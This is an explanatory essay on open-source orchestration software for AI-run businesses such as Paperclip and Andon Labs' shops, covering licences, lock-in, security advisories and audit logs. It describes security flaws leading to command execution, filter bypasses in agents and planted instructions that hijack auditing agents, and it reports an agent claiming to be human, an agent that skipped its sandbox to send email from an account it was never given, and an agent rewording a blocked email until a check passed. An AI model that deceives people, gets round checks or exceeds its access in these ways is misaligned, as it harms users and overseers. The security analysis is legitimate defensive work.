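# Open-source code for AI-run organisations: trust, security, lock-in and business incentives

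## What software runs an AI organisation, and what does it mean to open it?

An AI-run organisation is one in which AI agents make most of the day-to-day decisions and do most of the work. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps. For example, it might read a customer's email, look up the order, issue a refund and write the reply. A single agent needs little more than a model and some tools, but a company of agents also needs a way to settle who does which job, who may spend money and who answers to whom. Software called the orchestration layer does this by giving agents roles, tasks, budgets, permissions and schedules, and it records what they do. Some makers of this software publish the code for anyone to read and reuse, while others keep it private, and people disagree about which is better for users and for everyone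 else.

*What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) sets a stricter standard for what counts as an AI organisation. Gayan Benedict, a research fellow at MIT and former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, describes "AI-enabled autonomous organisations", which AI runs largely or entirely, with little or no direct human oversight. They pursue goals, adapt to their surroundings and coordinate action at scale. He expects people to build the first ones, but thinks a well-resourced AI might eventually found one on its own. Several of his examples use blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls), but he treats blockchains as optional. He wrote to warn that regulators would struggle to find anybody to hold responsible.

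In June 2025 Benedict did not think fully AI-run organisations existed yet. He pointed to a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which researchers staffed a simulated software company with AI agents, and the best model finished 24% of its tasks. The nearest real cases he could name were systems such as algorithmic trading and Amazon's supply-chain software, all inside ordinary companies. Newer models have since replaced those in the experiment, and by autumn 2026 a few real businesses have an agent as manager, though they are small and odd, and not obviously good businesses.

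Several of them belong to Andon Labs, a start-up that says in Y Combinator's *Jobs at Andon Labs* that it builds "Safe Autonomous Organizations without humans in the loop". Its first was a vending machine at the offices of the AI company Anthropic. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the agent in charge lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let the staff talk it into steep discounts. The founders then opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude model.

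Luna chose the logo, the interior and the stock, and hired two people. It also failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Humans signed the lease and helped with the permits. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. What goes by a single agent's name is usually a small hierarchy of agents. Fortune (2026) described a lead agent acting as chief executive, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café's kitchen, which has no stove.

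In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). In September Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), relaying a report by the news site SFGate, described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast, though the founders had said from the start that they did not expect a profit. The shop meets the looser definition but not quite Benedict's, since Andon Labs watches every interaction and steps in when it has to.

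Also in September, Andon Labs announced that it was "opening up the platform". That could mean renting out access to the software, publishing all of its code, or something in between, and a customer's position would be quite different in each case.

### How a Paperclip company works

Paperclip, an orchestration layer made by Paperclip Labs, Inc., already has public code. The company advertised it at launch as software for "zero-human companies". The index Ecosyste.ms dates its code repository to 2 March 2026. Paperclip's *Your company. Your servers. Your keys* reports that more than 100,000 people have since starred the project on GitHub, the site where most open projects keep their code. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to customers, so the count shows interest but is weak evidence of how many working businesses use the software. Paperclip's *Businesses run by agents, governed by humans*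 says that the company uses the software itself, with agents planning, building and reviewing much of the product while humans set direction and approve what ships.

To set up a company in Paperclip, the user first sets a goal. *Open-source orchestration for zero-human companies*, the project's page from around its launch, gives the example of building the leading AI note-taking app and bringing it to a million dollars in monthly revenue. The user then appoints a chief executive, an agent with a title, a job description and the top place in an organisation chart. The user acts as the board, above the chief executive.

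On its first run, the chief executive writes a strategy. According to Paperclip's *Approvals*, it cannot move any task to "in progress" until the human approves that strategy. To hire an agent, it files a request giving the proposed agent's name and role, the AI system that would power it, its monthly budget and the agent it would report to. The board can approve the request, reject it or repeatedly send it back for revision. It can also pause or terminate any agent and reassign any task without waiting for a request. However, a setting listed under "Hiring" in Paperclip's *Company Administration* turns off hire approval, so new hires go through immediately.

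Paperclip's agents wake, work and stop rather than running continuously, and Paperclip calls each waking a "heartbeat". The launch page showed a content writer waking every four hours and a social-media manager every twelve. According to the README (the front-page description in the code repository), these timers are optional in the current version, and agents wake mainly when someone assigns them work or sends a follow-up message.

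According to an early architecture note from Paperclip, the server then calls an adapter, which is code that connects it to that type of agent. The adapter starts the agent, for instance Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and gives it a prompt. The agent gets its task list from the server, checks out a task, does the work and updates the task's status. A lock stops a second agent from taking the same task. Afterwards the adapter collects the output and cost figures, and the server stores them with whatever the agent needs to resume later. Paperclip therefore assigns tasks and keeps records, while other programs do the reasoning and acting, a division the note calls "control plane, not execution plane".

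Each agent draws on a budget. Paperclip's *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run* works through the case of a research agent with $50 a month:

- At $40 of recorded spending, which is 80%, the server records a warning and the agent carries on.
- At $50 the server cancels the agent's queued and running work and refuses to start more. The agent keeps its tasks, and resumes when the board raises the budget or the month turns.
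- If spending stood at $47 and the next run cost $6, the total is $53 by the time the stop takes effect, plus whatever other runs had used in the meantime.

The overshoot happens because the server receives the cost of a run only when the run finishes. At launch the project promised hard limits and "no runaway costs", but its current description is much more careful. Work that an agent does on a flat-rate subscription to an AI service is recorded as costing $0, so a dollar cap would presumably never take effect.

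Board approval has a similar gap. It covers strategy and hires, but agents can also act through connected services such as GitHub or Notion. Paperclip controls those actions separately, with each set to "Allowed", "Ask first" or "Off". New actions normally start as "Allowed", including those that change data, so an agent may take consequential steps without approval unless the user has changed the settings.

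Finally, the server keeps a log of changes inside Paperclip, such as task assignments, approvals and budget stops. Each entry records the actor, the action, what was affected, the details of the change and the time. According to Paperclip's *Activity Log*, these entries are kept permanently, but transcripts of agents' runs may not be. How much the log records about what an agent does outside Paperclip depends on what the adapter captures.

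A user can also export the whole company as a folder of readable text files, which the web interface delivers as a single zip file. In the layout given by Paperclip's *Export & Import*, one file holds the company's name and goal, each agent has a file with its role and instructions, and a settings file lists adapters and budgets. The package can also include projects, skills and tasks. Someone else can import it, even straight from GitHub, and get a company with the same organisation chart and job descriptions. The imported agents start with their scheduled heartbeats off, so that they don't spend the importer's money unexpectedly. Paperclip keeps a public repository of ready-made companies, and at launch it promised a marketplace under the slogan "Download a business", with a twelve-agent crypto trading desk among the samples.

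The package leaves out stored secrets such as passwords and keys, and the activity log is not among its listed contents. For a full recovery, the project tells users to rely on database backups. The package can also include more than the user intended. The export guide says machine-specific file paths are never included, but the README warns that local paths and plain settings values can remain and advises a review before sharing. A password entered as an ordinary setting could therefore be exported with the company.

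### The layers, and who controls them

A company can move its setup elsewhere without its history or the software that ran it, which suggests that an AI-run organisation is made up of several layers. "Open" means something different for each layer.

| Layer | In a Paperclip company | What "open" would mean | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Whichever model each agent calls, such as Claude | Anyone can download the trained parameters and run them | The laboratory that trained it |
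| Agent program | Claude Code, Codex, Pi and others | Anyone can read and change the code that feeds the model its context and carries out its actions | An AI laboratory or an independent project |
| Orchestration layer | Paperclip itself | Anyone can read, run, change and pass on the code | The vendor or the project's maintainers; a user who hosts it controls that copy |
| Configuration | Goal, job descriptions, prompts, reporting lines, budgets | The operator publishes the files, or can at least take them elsewhere | The operator |
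| Stored data and memory | Tasks, documents, approvals, the log, secrets | The operator can get a full copy out; outsiders such as auditors can inspect part of it | Whoever hosts the database |
| Machines | The server running Paperclip, and the data centres running the models | The operator can choose the hardware; outsiders can verify which program it runs | The operator or a cloud company, and the model's provider |

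Publishing Paperclip's code opens one row of that table. An outsider who reads all of it can learn exactly how hire approval works, but not whether a given company has switched it on, which is configuration, or whom that company has hired, which is data.

Data also passes between the layers. Paperclip's users can self-host, which means running the software on machines they control, and their company's records then sit in their own database. But if they use a commercial model, each time an agent works, its program sends the task, the files it reads and the results of its actions to the model's provider. Paperclip says this on its site, and adds that the software sends the firm anonymous usage statistics unless the user turns that off.

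People disagree about how much the openness of any single layer is worth. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued in a 2026 essay that the debate about open AI focuses far too much on models and their licences. In his view, being able to swap components easily matters more than licences in keeping a market open. For example, Unix grew as a collaborative project although AT&T owned it, while OpenOffice was nominally open but came as one large block of code and never attracted much of a community. Paperclip does fairly well by this standard where orchestration connects to the agent program, because its adapters let a user replace Claude Code with Codex without changing the chart. O'Reilly also cites the developer Drew Breunig's observation that, with each new generation of frontier models, more of the product's behaviour moves from layers that users can edit into the model's parameters.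 If Breunig is right, an open orchestration layer controls a shrinking share of what an agent does.

### Kinds of licence

For the layers made of code, the licence determines what "open" means. Open source is the most permissive of the usual terms and lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the code. Paperclip is open source under the short MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice in copies. Anyone may fork Paperclip (copy the code and develop it separately) and sell the result.

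Anyone can read source-available code, but its licence restricts what they may do with it. One example is n8n, a tool for automating business processes that now includes AI agents. Most of its code is under a "Sustainable Use License" that limits how it can be used, and some files require a paid enterprise licence. Paperclip, which competes with n8n to some degree, classes it as source-available rather than open source, which seems fair given those terms. Source-available and open-source code are easy to confuse because anyone can read both on GitHub.

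Open core is more a business model than a licence. The vendor makes the basic product open source and sells further features on closed, commercial terms. Langfuse, a tool for recording and inspecting what AI applications do, works this way. Its core needs no licence key, but according to Langfuse's *License keys*, a paid key unlocks features including finer access roles, rules for how long to retain data, and audit logs (records of who did what, when, and with whose permission). Charging for audit logs matters to anyone who wants open code because it helps with oversight. Paperclip, by contrast, includes its activity log in the free version.

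A model has open weights when its developer publishes its weights, the billions of trained parameters that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. People can then run and adapt the model, but the weights show them little about why it behaves as it does. GLM and Kimi, two families of models from Chinese companies, are current examples. Breunig told O'Reilly that he uses them because they follow instructions better inside an agent program he built, not to save money.

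### What people dispute

One of four disputed claims about publishing an orchestration layer is that open code lets people check what the software does. Paperclip tells users where their data goes and adds, "Open source is how you check that list yourself." In principle, anyone could also check the budget stops or the approval rules.

Another argument for open code is that it prevents lock-in, where a customer accepts worse terms from a supplier because leaving would cost too much. If Paperclip Labs raised its prices or shut down, a user could keep running the existing copy or pay someone else to maintain it.

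The opposing claim is that open code helps attackers. Anyone who can read the approval rules to check them can also look for ways around them. Someone who wants to run a fraud with thirty agents gets the organisation chart, scheduling and budget control for free, like any other user.

The remaining claim is that a firm that publishes its orchestration layer may be giving away something it could have sold, because rivals can host the code and charge for it. Paperclip Labs has opened a waiting list for its own paid hosting service, but the MIT licence allows any competitor to offer the same software.

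## Do outsiders find the faults in published code?

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known version of the argument that they do. In a 1997 essay on how volunteers built Linux, he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read the code, each fault will look obvious to somebody. If that holds for an orchestration layer, users don't have to take Paperclip Labs' word that a budget stop or an approval rule works, because some stranger will have checked. Five things have to go right for this to happen:

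1. Anyone may look at the code. This takes a public repository and a licence that allows it, and the published code has to match the code that people actually run.
2. Some readers have both the skill and a motive. They may run the software themselves, sell security services, or want a reward or a reputation. A project with many users can still have hardly any careful readers, if each user assumes that others have checked.
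3. Whoever finds a fault reports it to the maintainers, the people who decide what enters the codebase and who repair its faults. Finders need a private way to do this, and they have to prefer it to using the fault or selling it to attackers.
4. The maintainers repair the fault. They need time, and they need to understand the underlying mistake, or they may fix only the example in the report.
5. Users install the patch. They need to hear about it and put up with an interruption to a running system. When they host the software themselves, the vendor can't do this for them.

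Organisations without staff may need outsiders to read their code more than ordinary organisations do. In an ordinary firm, a bookkeeper who sees an odd invoice can ask about it, refuse to pay it or call a regulator. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that tips had uncovered 43% of the fraud cases it studied, and that about half of those tips came from employees. Those were frauds against employers, so they are only indirect evidence about wrongdoing by a company itself. A company run by AI agents has no human bookkeeper, and although its operator could instruct an agent to flag suspicious payments, the operator could also delete that instruction. Outside readers can only partly replace the bookkeeper, because they might find a faulty approval rule in the code but won't see the invoices.

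### Three flaws in Paperclip

Outsiders found serious faults in Paperclip. *Breaking the Paperclip*, a technical report by Sagi Layani that Oasis Security published in August 2026, describes three of them and gives their scores on CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs up to 10.

The flaws were dangerous because of how Paperclip starts its agents. One of its adapters runs whatever command the agent's configuration contains, with the same permissions as Paperclip itself. This feature is legitimate, since users may want agents that Paperclip's developers have never heard of, but it also means that anyone who can add and wake an agent can run any program on the server.

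A Paperclip company is shared as a folder of text files that describe a business, including its job titles and budgets. The files can also choose the adapter and supply its command, so importing a stranger's company is much like installing a stranger's program. In a blog post also called *Breaking the Paperclip*, Layani (2026) compares such a file to a Dockerfile, which determines what software runs on a machine and how. Paperclip's developers had treated imports as transfers of data and checked them on that basis.

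The flaw that scored 10.0 affected "authenticated" mode, the setup for servers that people sign in to. Paperclip let only the server's administrator create a company directly, but any account with board-level access could create one by importing it. By default, anyone could get that access by registering without confirming an email address and then approving their own request for a lasting access key. A stranger could therefore run commands on the server. Layani thinks the mistake was trusting a credential that people can issue to themselves.

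Imported agents started with their timers off, but this protected only the importer's budget, because whoever had imported the company could wake the agent by hand. Paperclip fixed this by applying one rule to both routes. Only an administrator can now import a new company, and importing into an existing company requires access to it. Paperclip kept registration open so that new users could sign themselves up.

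Authenticated mode also had the flaw that scored 8.3. Several parts of the server answered requests without checking who sent them. A caller who knew the identifier of an agent's run could read the tasks connected with it, even if the tasks belonged to someone else's company. Anyone could read the instructions Paperclip gives its agents, along with the server's version and settings. The developers had assumed that each part of the server would do its own checking, so a single forgotten check left that part unprotected. Paperclip added the missing checks, limited what strangers could learn about the server, and wrote more tests. Layani recommends that servers like this refuse all requests by default, except at a short list of public addresses.

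The remaining flaw, rated 9.6, affected people running Paperclip on their own computers. In "local trusted" mode, the default for such installations, the server treated every request from the same machine as coming from its administrator, including requests a web browser sent on a website's instructions. A website can use a technique called DNS rebinding to make the browser treat the user's computer as part of the site. A Paperclip user who opened a malicious page could have let a stranger import a company and run commands with the user's privileges. Paperclip now rejects requests addressed to unfamiliar hostnames. It also restricts which adapters some imports may use, and it sends imported agents through the company's hiring approval where the company requires it.

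Oasis sells software for managing the access rights of machines and AI agents, and the report ends by promoting it. This gives the company a reason to make the flaws sound serious and widespread. Layani's blog post calls all three critical, while his technical report rates the 8.3 flaw only as high. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told the trade site SC Media that this flaw was worth patching but not in the same class as the other two. Oasis's claim that patching each agent tool separately can't solve the problem at scale deserves the most suspicion, because it is also the argument for buying the company's product. Paperclip confirmed the flaws by publishing advisories about them and changing the code.

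### Who else was looking

CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN400* (2026), a bulletin from the security team of France's research and education network, reproduces five advisories that Paperclip published on 16 April. They came from five different reporters, including Layani, who reported the 8.3 flaw. Paperclip's public repository was then about six weeks old.

One of the five reports shows how access to the code can help outsiders find faults. Within days of Paperclip's first repair of the import flaw, an AI-assisted scanner called pwnkit used that repair as a starting point to look for the same mistake elsewhere. It found that any signed-in user could create an access key for an agent in somebody else's company. A neighbouring function, twelve lines further down in the same file, had the correct check. The reporter confirmed the flaw by hand on a test server and complained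 that the maintainers had repaired one function without examining the ones beside it. A second person reported the same flaw separately, and both reports list a score of 10.0.

On 13 April, a reporter found a fault that scored 9.8 and submitted it the same day. Paperclip responded quickly, releasing a fixed version on 16 April.

The last of the five began by accident, when a user discovered that a Codex agent running under Paperclip could read their Gmail mailbox and had sent a real email from it to an outside party. The user had connected the Gmail account to ChatGPT but never to Paperclip. The user then looked through the installed code and found that Paperclip by default let new agents of this type skip Codex's own approval prompts and its sandbox (the barrier that limits what a program can touch). When Paperclip published the advisory, it listed no patched version.

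This is fairly good evidence for the first four steps of the argument, at least for a project that gets a lot of attention. People with no evident connection to each other looked, found serious faults and reported them, and the maintainers fixed most of them quickly. It is weaker evidence that the code had to be public. The email incident was discovered through use of the software, and a skilled tester might have found some of the other faults by probing a running server. The faults were also quite basic. Missing permission checks are among the first things a security reviewer looks for, yet these got past whatever review Paperclip's humans and agents did before release.

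### From report to patch to protection

Paperclip's release notes, *v2026.325.0* (2026), announced full company import and export on 25 March. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) dates the advisory on the import flaw to 10 April, sixteen days later. Layani doesn't say when he told Paperclip about the flaw. If it arrived with the feature, he must have found and reported it within those sixteen days, but earlier versions may already have contained some import code.

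The sources also give three different versions for the repair. The pwnkit report puts a first patch in 2026.410.0, which would be 10 April, since Paperclip's version numbers contain the date. Paperclip's *v2026.414.0* lists the repair among its security changes and urges all users to upgrade. Layani names 2026.416.0, which Paperclip's *v2026.416.0* (2026) dates to 16 April. The patch came out either on the day of the advisory or up to six days later.

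The records are even less clear about which version fixed the DNS rebinding flaw. Layani's technical report and Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* both give 0.3.1. But Paperclip's *v0.3.1* (2026) dates that version to 12 March, before Paperclip had announced the import feature that the demonstrated attack used. Layani's blog post puts all the repairs in 2026.416.0 instead. His technical report elsewhere describes the hostname check as later hardening, which would place it after that version. The number 0.3.1 may be an error in Paperclip's advisories. The advisory on the 8.3 flaw also lists versions below 0.3.1 as affected, although its test results came from a server running 2026.403.0. A user could easily misjudge from these records whether an old copy is safe.

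Oasis published its full account on 4 or 5 August, nearly four months after the patches. Attackers had little to learn from it by then, because the April advisories already contained working details. According to Rapid7's *Weekly Metasploit Update* (2026), a module for taking over unpatched Paperclip servers was publicly available by 19 June in Metasploit, a toolkit that both security testers and attackers use.

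SC Media used the word "exploited" in its headline about the import flaw, but its article described no attack. Users who had not installed the patch were still at risk. A vendor that hosts its software can update every copy at once, but Paperclip could only urge people to upgrade, and some self-hosting users probably never read release notes.

### What a count of faults can tell

Other open agent projects have similar problems. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of six of them (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) with Agent Audit, a tool that examines source code without running it. The tool produced 617 findings and classed 269 of them (44%) as critical. In 64% of the findings, a function that an agent can call accepted input from the AI model without checking it. An attacker who can influence what the model reads may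 be able to influence what it passes to these functions.

The scan by Nian and colleagues is better evidence that agent developers often leave input unchecked than of how many security holes their projects have. The paper presents the scan as a conservative lower bound on how insecure the projects are, which seems too strong. The scanner matches patterns in the code, and some matches will be harmless, for instance because another part of the program checks the input. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier, and even those are not demonstrated attacks. Several of the projects are also research code that few people would run a business on.

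The tool's developers also compared it with Bandit and Semgrep, two widely used general-purpose scanners. Neither scanner found any of the faults in the configuration of MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. This matters for the second step of the argument because an outsider who is diligent and skilled in ordinary software security can still miss faults specific to agents.

The security company Adversa AI tested 11 popular open-source agents that write code or operate a computer (SC Media, *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents*, 2026). Many such agents have a filter that checks each command before it runs and blocks dangerous ones. But the shell, the program that runs the command, expands and rewrites the text after the filter has checked it, so a command can pass the filter and then become destructive. Adversa found five kinds of bypass, and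 10 of the 11 agents were vulnerable to at least some of them. Only Continue, which evaluates commands in several stages, blocked everything Adversa tried.

The researchers blamed the common practice of filtering commands by matching text. If they are right, making code public did not prevent a weak design from becoming standard across many projects, and it may have helped the design spread, since developers borrow from each other. But a project that wants to do better can now study how Continue does it.

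OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, has also had plenty of scrutiny. It spread rapidly after its release in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Oasis found a flaw in it that let a malicious website break into a copy running on a visitor's machine, and IBM dates the fix to 26 February 2026. Eli Ainhorn of Noma Labs, another security company, told SC Media that he saw the same failure in Paperclip, OpenClaw and two other cases, where weak or missing checks guarded tools with extreme privileges.

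A long list of published security advisories for OpenClaw or Paperclip could mean either bad code or good inspection, so advisory counts alone don't show which project is safer. Suppose an open product has 200 faults and inspectors find half of them, while a closed one has 400 faults and inspectors find 5%. The open product then has 100 advisories and the closed one has 20, although the closed one has twice as many faults. The closed vendor might even repair its 20 without announcing them, which would bring its count to zero.

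Neither the Agent Audit scan nor Adversa's survey included a closed product, so we can't tell from either whether publishing the code made the agents safer or less safe. A fair comparison would need open and closed products of similar purpose, size and age. The same testers would spend the same time on each product, with access to its source code, and count the faults they could confirm. They would also record how long each fault had existed and how long users waited for protection after someone reported it.

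Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many faults a product has, by a method biologists also use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's faults, so its own 20 are perhaps a third of the total, which would be 60. The estimate is usually too low because everybody finds the easy faults. Two of the people who reported flaws in Paperclip in April found the same one, but both knew of the earlier repair to neighbouring code and may have been following the same clue, so their overlap is only weak evidence that few faults remain.

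### Unread code and tired maintainers

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, is one of the two best-known examples of collective auditing failing in ordinary software. It was a fault in OpenSSL, the free encryption library behind a large share of the web's secure sites, and it let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for about two years, and some of the world's richest companies relied on it. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Teams at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon eventually found the fault independently, so people with the skill to find it existed, but they apparently hadn't been examining this code.

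The xz attack of 2024 targeted the software's maintainer. Xz is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and one unpaid volunteer looked after it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and added a backdoor (a hidden way in). Part of it appeared only in the packaged releases, so a careful reader of the public repository would have missed a crucial piece. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He could trace the cause because the code was open, and he did so before the main stable versions of Linux had adopted the compromised releases. But the discovery depended so much on one person's curiosity that it would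 be hard to say the system worked.

AI tools could relieve the shortage of careful readers, since a model can read an entire codebase, including the parts that bore people. Whether this helps maintainers depends on the quality and number of the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, has publicly described both good and bad results. He ended curl's cash rewards for security reports in January 2026, after reports of faults invented by AI models had taken up much of his team's time. In earlier years more than 15% of the reports had described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Yet in autumn 2025 a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of suspected faults that he had found with AI tools, and the team made about 50 repairs as a result. Rogers understood what he was sending, whereas many of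 the people hoping for a reward seem to have just pasted in a model's output.

By spring 2026, Stenberg said he was getting less rubbish but a flood of reports, many of them very good, which took up hours of his day. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, described an increase from two or three a week a couple of years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to keep up. The early fear that AI would overwhelm maintainers with nonsense now looks partly out of date, but correct reports take time too. Someone has to confirm each one, write a repair that also covers the neighbouring code, and release a new version before attackers exploit the fault.

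Paperclip's experience in April fits this later pattern. The pwnkit report was accurate, and the person who submitted it had confirmed the fault and suggested a fix, which saved the maintainers some work. They still had to deal with a duplicate that week, along with the other advisories. A company that sells services around its code can pay people to do this work, whereas OpenSSL in 2014 and xz in 2024 mostly could not.

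Using AI agents to read the code also carries a risk. Researchers at the AI Now Institute showed that an attacker can take control of someone's computer by planting instructions in an open codebase that the person asks an agent to check for faults. An outsider who audits a stranger's AI company this way should use a computer with nothing valuable on it.

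## What can published code not show?

Even a full review of Paperclip's code that found no problems would not show how any particular company using it behaves. The agents' decisions come mostly from an AI model, which works from instructions and records that the operator keeps private. The operator may also run a different version of Paperclip from the one on GitHub. Other evidence, such as logs or signed statements from the server's hardware, can show outsiders some of this, but they nearly always need the operator's help to get it.

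### Same code, different behaviour

An agent's behaviour can change while its public code stays the same. Suppose an agent that handles complaints for an online shop refuses a refund on Monday that it would have granted on Friday. The model's provider may have replaced the model over the weekend. The operator may have added a line about protecting profits to the agent's instructions, or the agent may have saved a note that this customer complains a lot. Or the complaint might contain a sentence that the model mistook for an instruction.

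Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, wrote *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI* around a talk on open-source AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. She thinks opening a system's code and data does less for security in AI than in ordinary software. The common argument is that openness lets outsiders verify what goes on inside a system, but she says most machine learning is probabilistic and nobody can reliably predict what a model will do. She still calls openness "a step change better than closed black boxes", and she wants the most open projects to set the standard for documenting code and data.

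A reader can't work out a model's reply from its billions of parameters without running it, and can't run it on every complaint a customer might write. Randomness is probably the smaller part of the problem, since an operator can usually switch most of it off and get much the same reply to the same input. Ordinary code also surprises people, as the Heartbleed bug did, but a programmer can at least follow a rule from its condition to its effect.

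Defenders of open orchestration code can reply that many of the important rules are ordinary code. To require approval for large refunds, an operator can write "ask a human before refunding more than $500" in the agent's instructions, but this works only if the model follows them. Alternatively, the program that sends payments can block any refund above $500 that has no recorded approval. An unapproved refund then can't go out by that route, whatever text the model produces. Permissions and budgets can also be enforced in code that anyone can read.

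I think this reply is right, but it covers only what the agents are able to do. Under Paperclip's defaults, new actions in connected services normally need no approval. An agent that may send email without asking can promise a customer almost anything, and somebody has to read the emails to find out what it promised.

### What a record of actions has to contain

Developers publish records of their systems' runs much less often than code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run. These were mostly research projects, whose developers want other people to check their results. A business has customers' data to protect and less reason to publish its records.

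*Auditable Agents*, the April 2026 paper that reported the scan of six open agent projects, is mainly about what these records should contain. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. An auditor then has to reach a verdict, written as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and each part needs its own evidence. Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the record's protection against tampering.

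The requirement for s is "action recoverability", which means the record has to include every action that a policy might cover, in enough detail to reconstruct it. If an entry shows that an agent queried a database but leaves out the query and the result, the auditor can't tell what the agent looked up or what it found.

For c, the paper calls for "lifecycle coverage", meaning a record of the failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers around an action. For example, if a policy check blocked an agent's first email and the agent reworded it until it got through, a log with only the final email would make it look as if the email had passed the first time.

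"Policy checkability" concerns ν and covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", not rules such as "treat customers fairly". A check has three possible results: comply, violate or undecidable. If every relevant entry lacks a field that the rule depends on, the result is undecidable however long the log is. For example, a million payment records with no approval field can't show whether anyone approved the payments.

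To establish r, the auditor needs "responsibility attribution", a chain that traces an action from the agent that took it back to the agent, tool or person that triggered it. Finally, σ depends on "evidence integrity", which the paper grades from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can alter entries without detection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, cryptography links each entry to the one before, and at level 3, the entries also carry digital signatures.

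Paperclip's activity log would cover approvals fairly well but the disclosed email less well, since it may capture little of what an agent does outside Paperclip. A self-hosting operator also controls the database and could presumably edit the log's entries, which Paperclip describes as permanent, unless something outside the database prevented it.

Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier proposals and tools for testing, monitoring or auditing AI systems, and none met all five requirements. They most often fell short on context and protection against tampering. The comparison was based on what published papers specify, so it shows little about undisclosed features of commercial products.

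The paper also has evidence that better records needn't slow agents down much. Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers, intercepts each action before it happens, checks it against the operator's policies and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The researchers chose the attacks themselves and acknowledge that they haven't yet taken a deployed system through a complete audit. Aegis was also more reliable at recording which agent acted than which agent had delegated the task.

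### X's published feed code

The social network X has published the code around a private model several times, and each release has left out something important. The first release was in March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk had revealed "portions" of the code that decides which posts people see, partly to settle suspicions that Twitter was "shadow banning" users (quietly reducing their reach). New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) noted that key parameters, model weights and the data were missing. In its description of the code, X mentioned a separate internal repository and said the public one had no top-level build file, which made it hard for outsiders to assemble a working program.

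X published a new version of its algorithm's source code on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised to release an update every four weeks. PPC Land (2026) called the release "the complete source code", but researchers interviewed in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) strongly disagreed. John Thickstun of Cornell University called it "redacted" and said people couldn't really use it for an audit.

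Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the 2023 version had calculated each post's score from its likes, shares and replies. In the new version, a model similar to X's chatbot Grok predicts how likely the user is to like or share the post. X had published the code for running this model but not the model itself. Citing security, it also withheld how much each kind of response counts, which it had disclosed in 2023. The newer release therefore gave outsiders less information about how X ranked posts, partly because more of the ranking happened inside a model.

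X released much more of its code on 13 August 2026. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the public code grew to 10 or 15 times its former size and now included the weights for different responses. X still held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would use them to avoid detection. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) adds that outside researchers had trained and run the scoring system before the release. This is good evidence that the code works, but weaker evidence about X's own feed, because a model trained by outsiders may not rank posts as X's does.

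X also launched a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can look up the labels that X has put on their accounts and posts. By 22 September, the page also listed posts that X had withheld in particular countries for legal reasons, according to Infobae's *X de Elon Musk lanza función para avisar a usuarios* (2026). Unlike published code, the page gives people stored data about their own cases, though they still have to trust X that the list is complete.

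Announcing the August release, Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said he wanted the public to be able to answer the question "Is X fair?" for themselves. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, summarised in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). It suggests that turning on the "For You" feed moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. The effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. This effect would be hard to discover by reading the code, even with every weight included, because it depends on what people post and how readers react.

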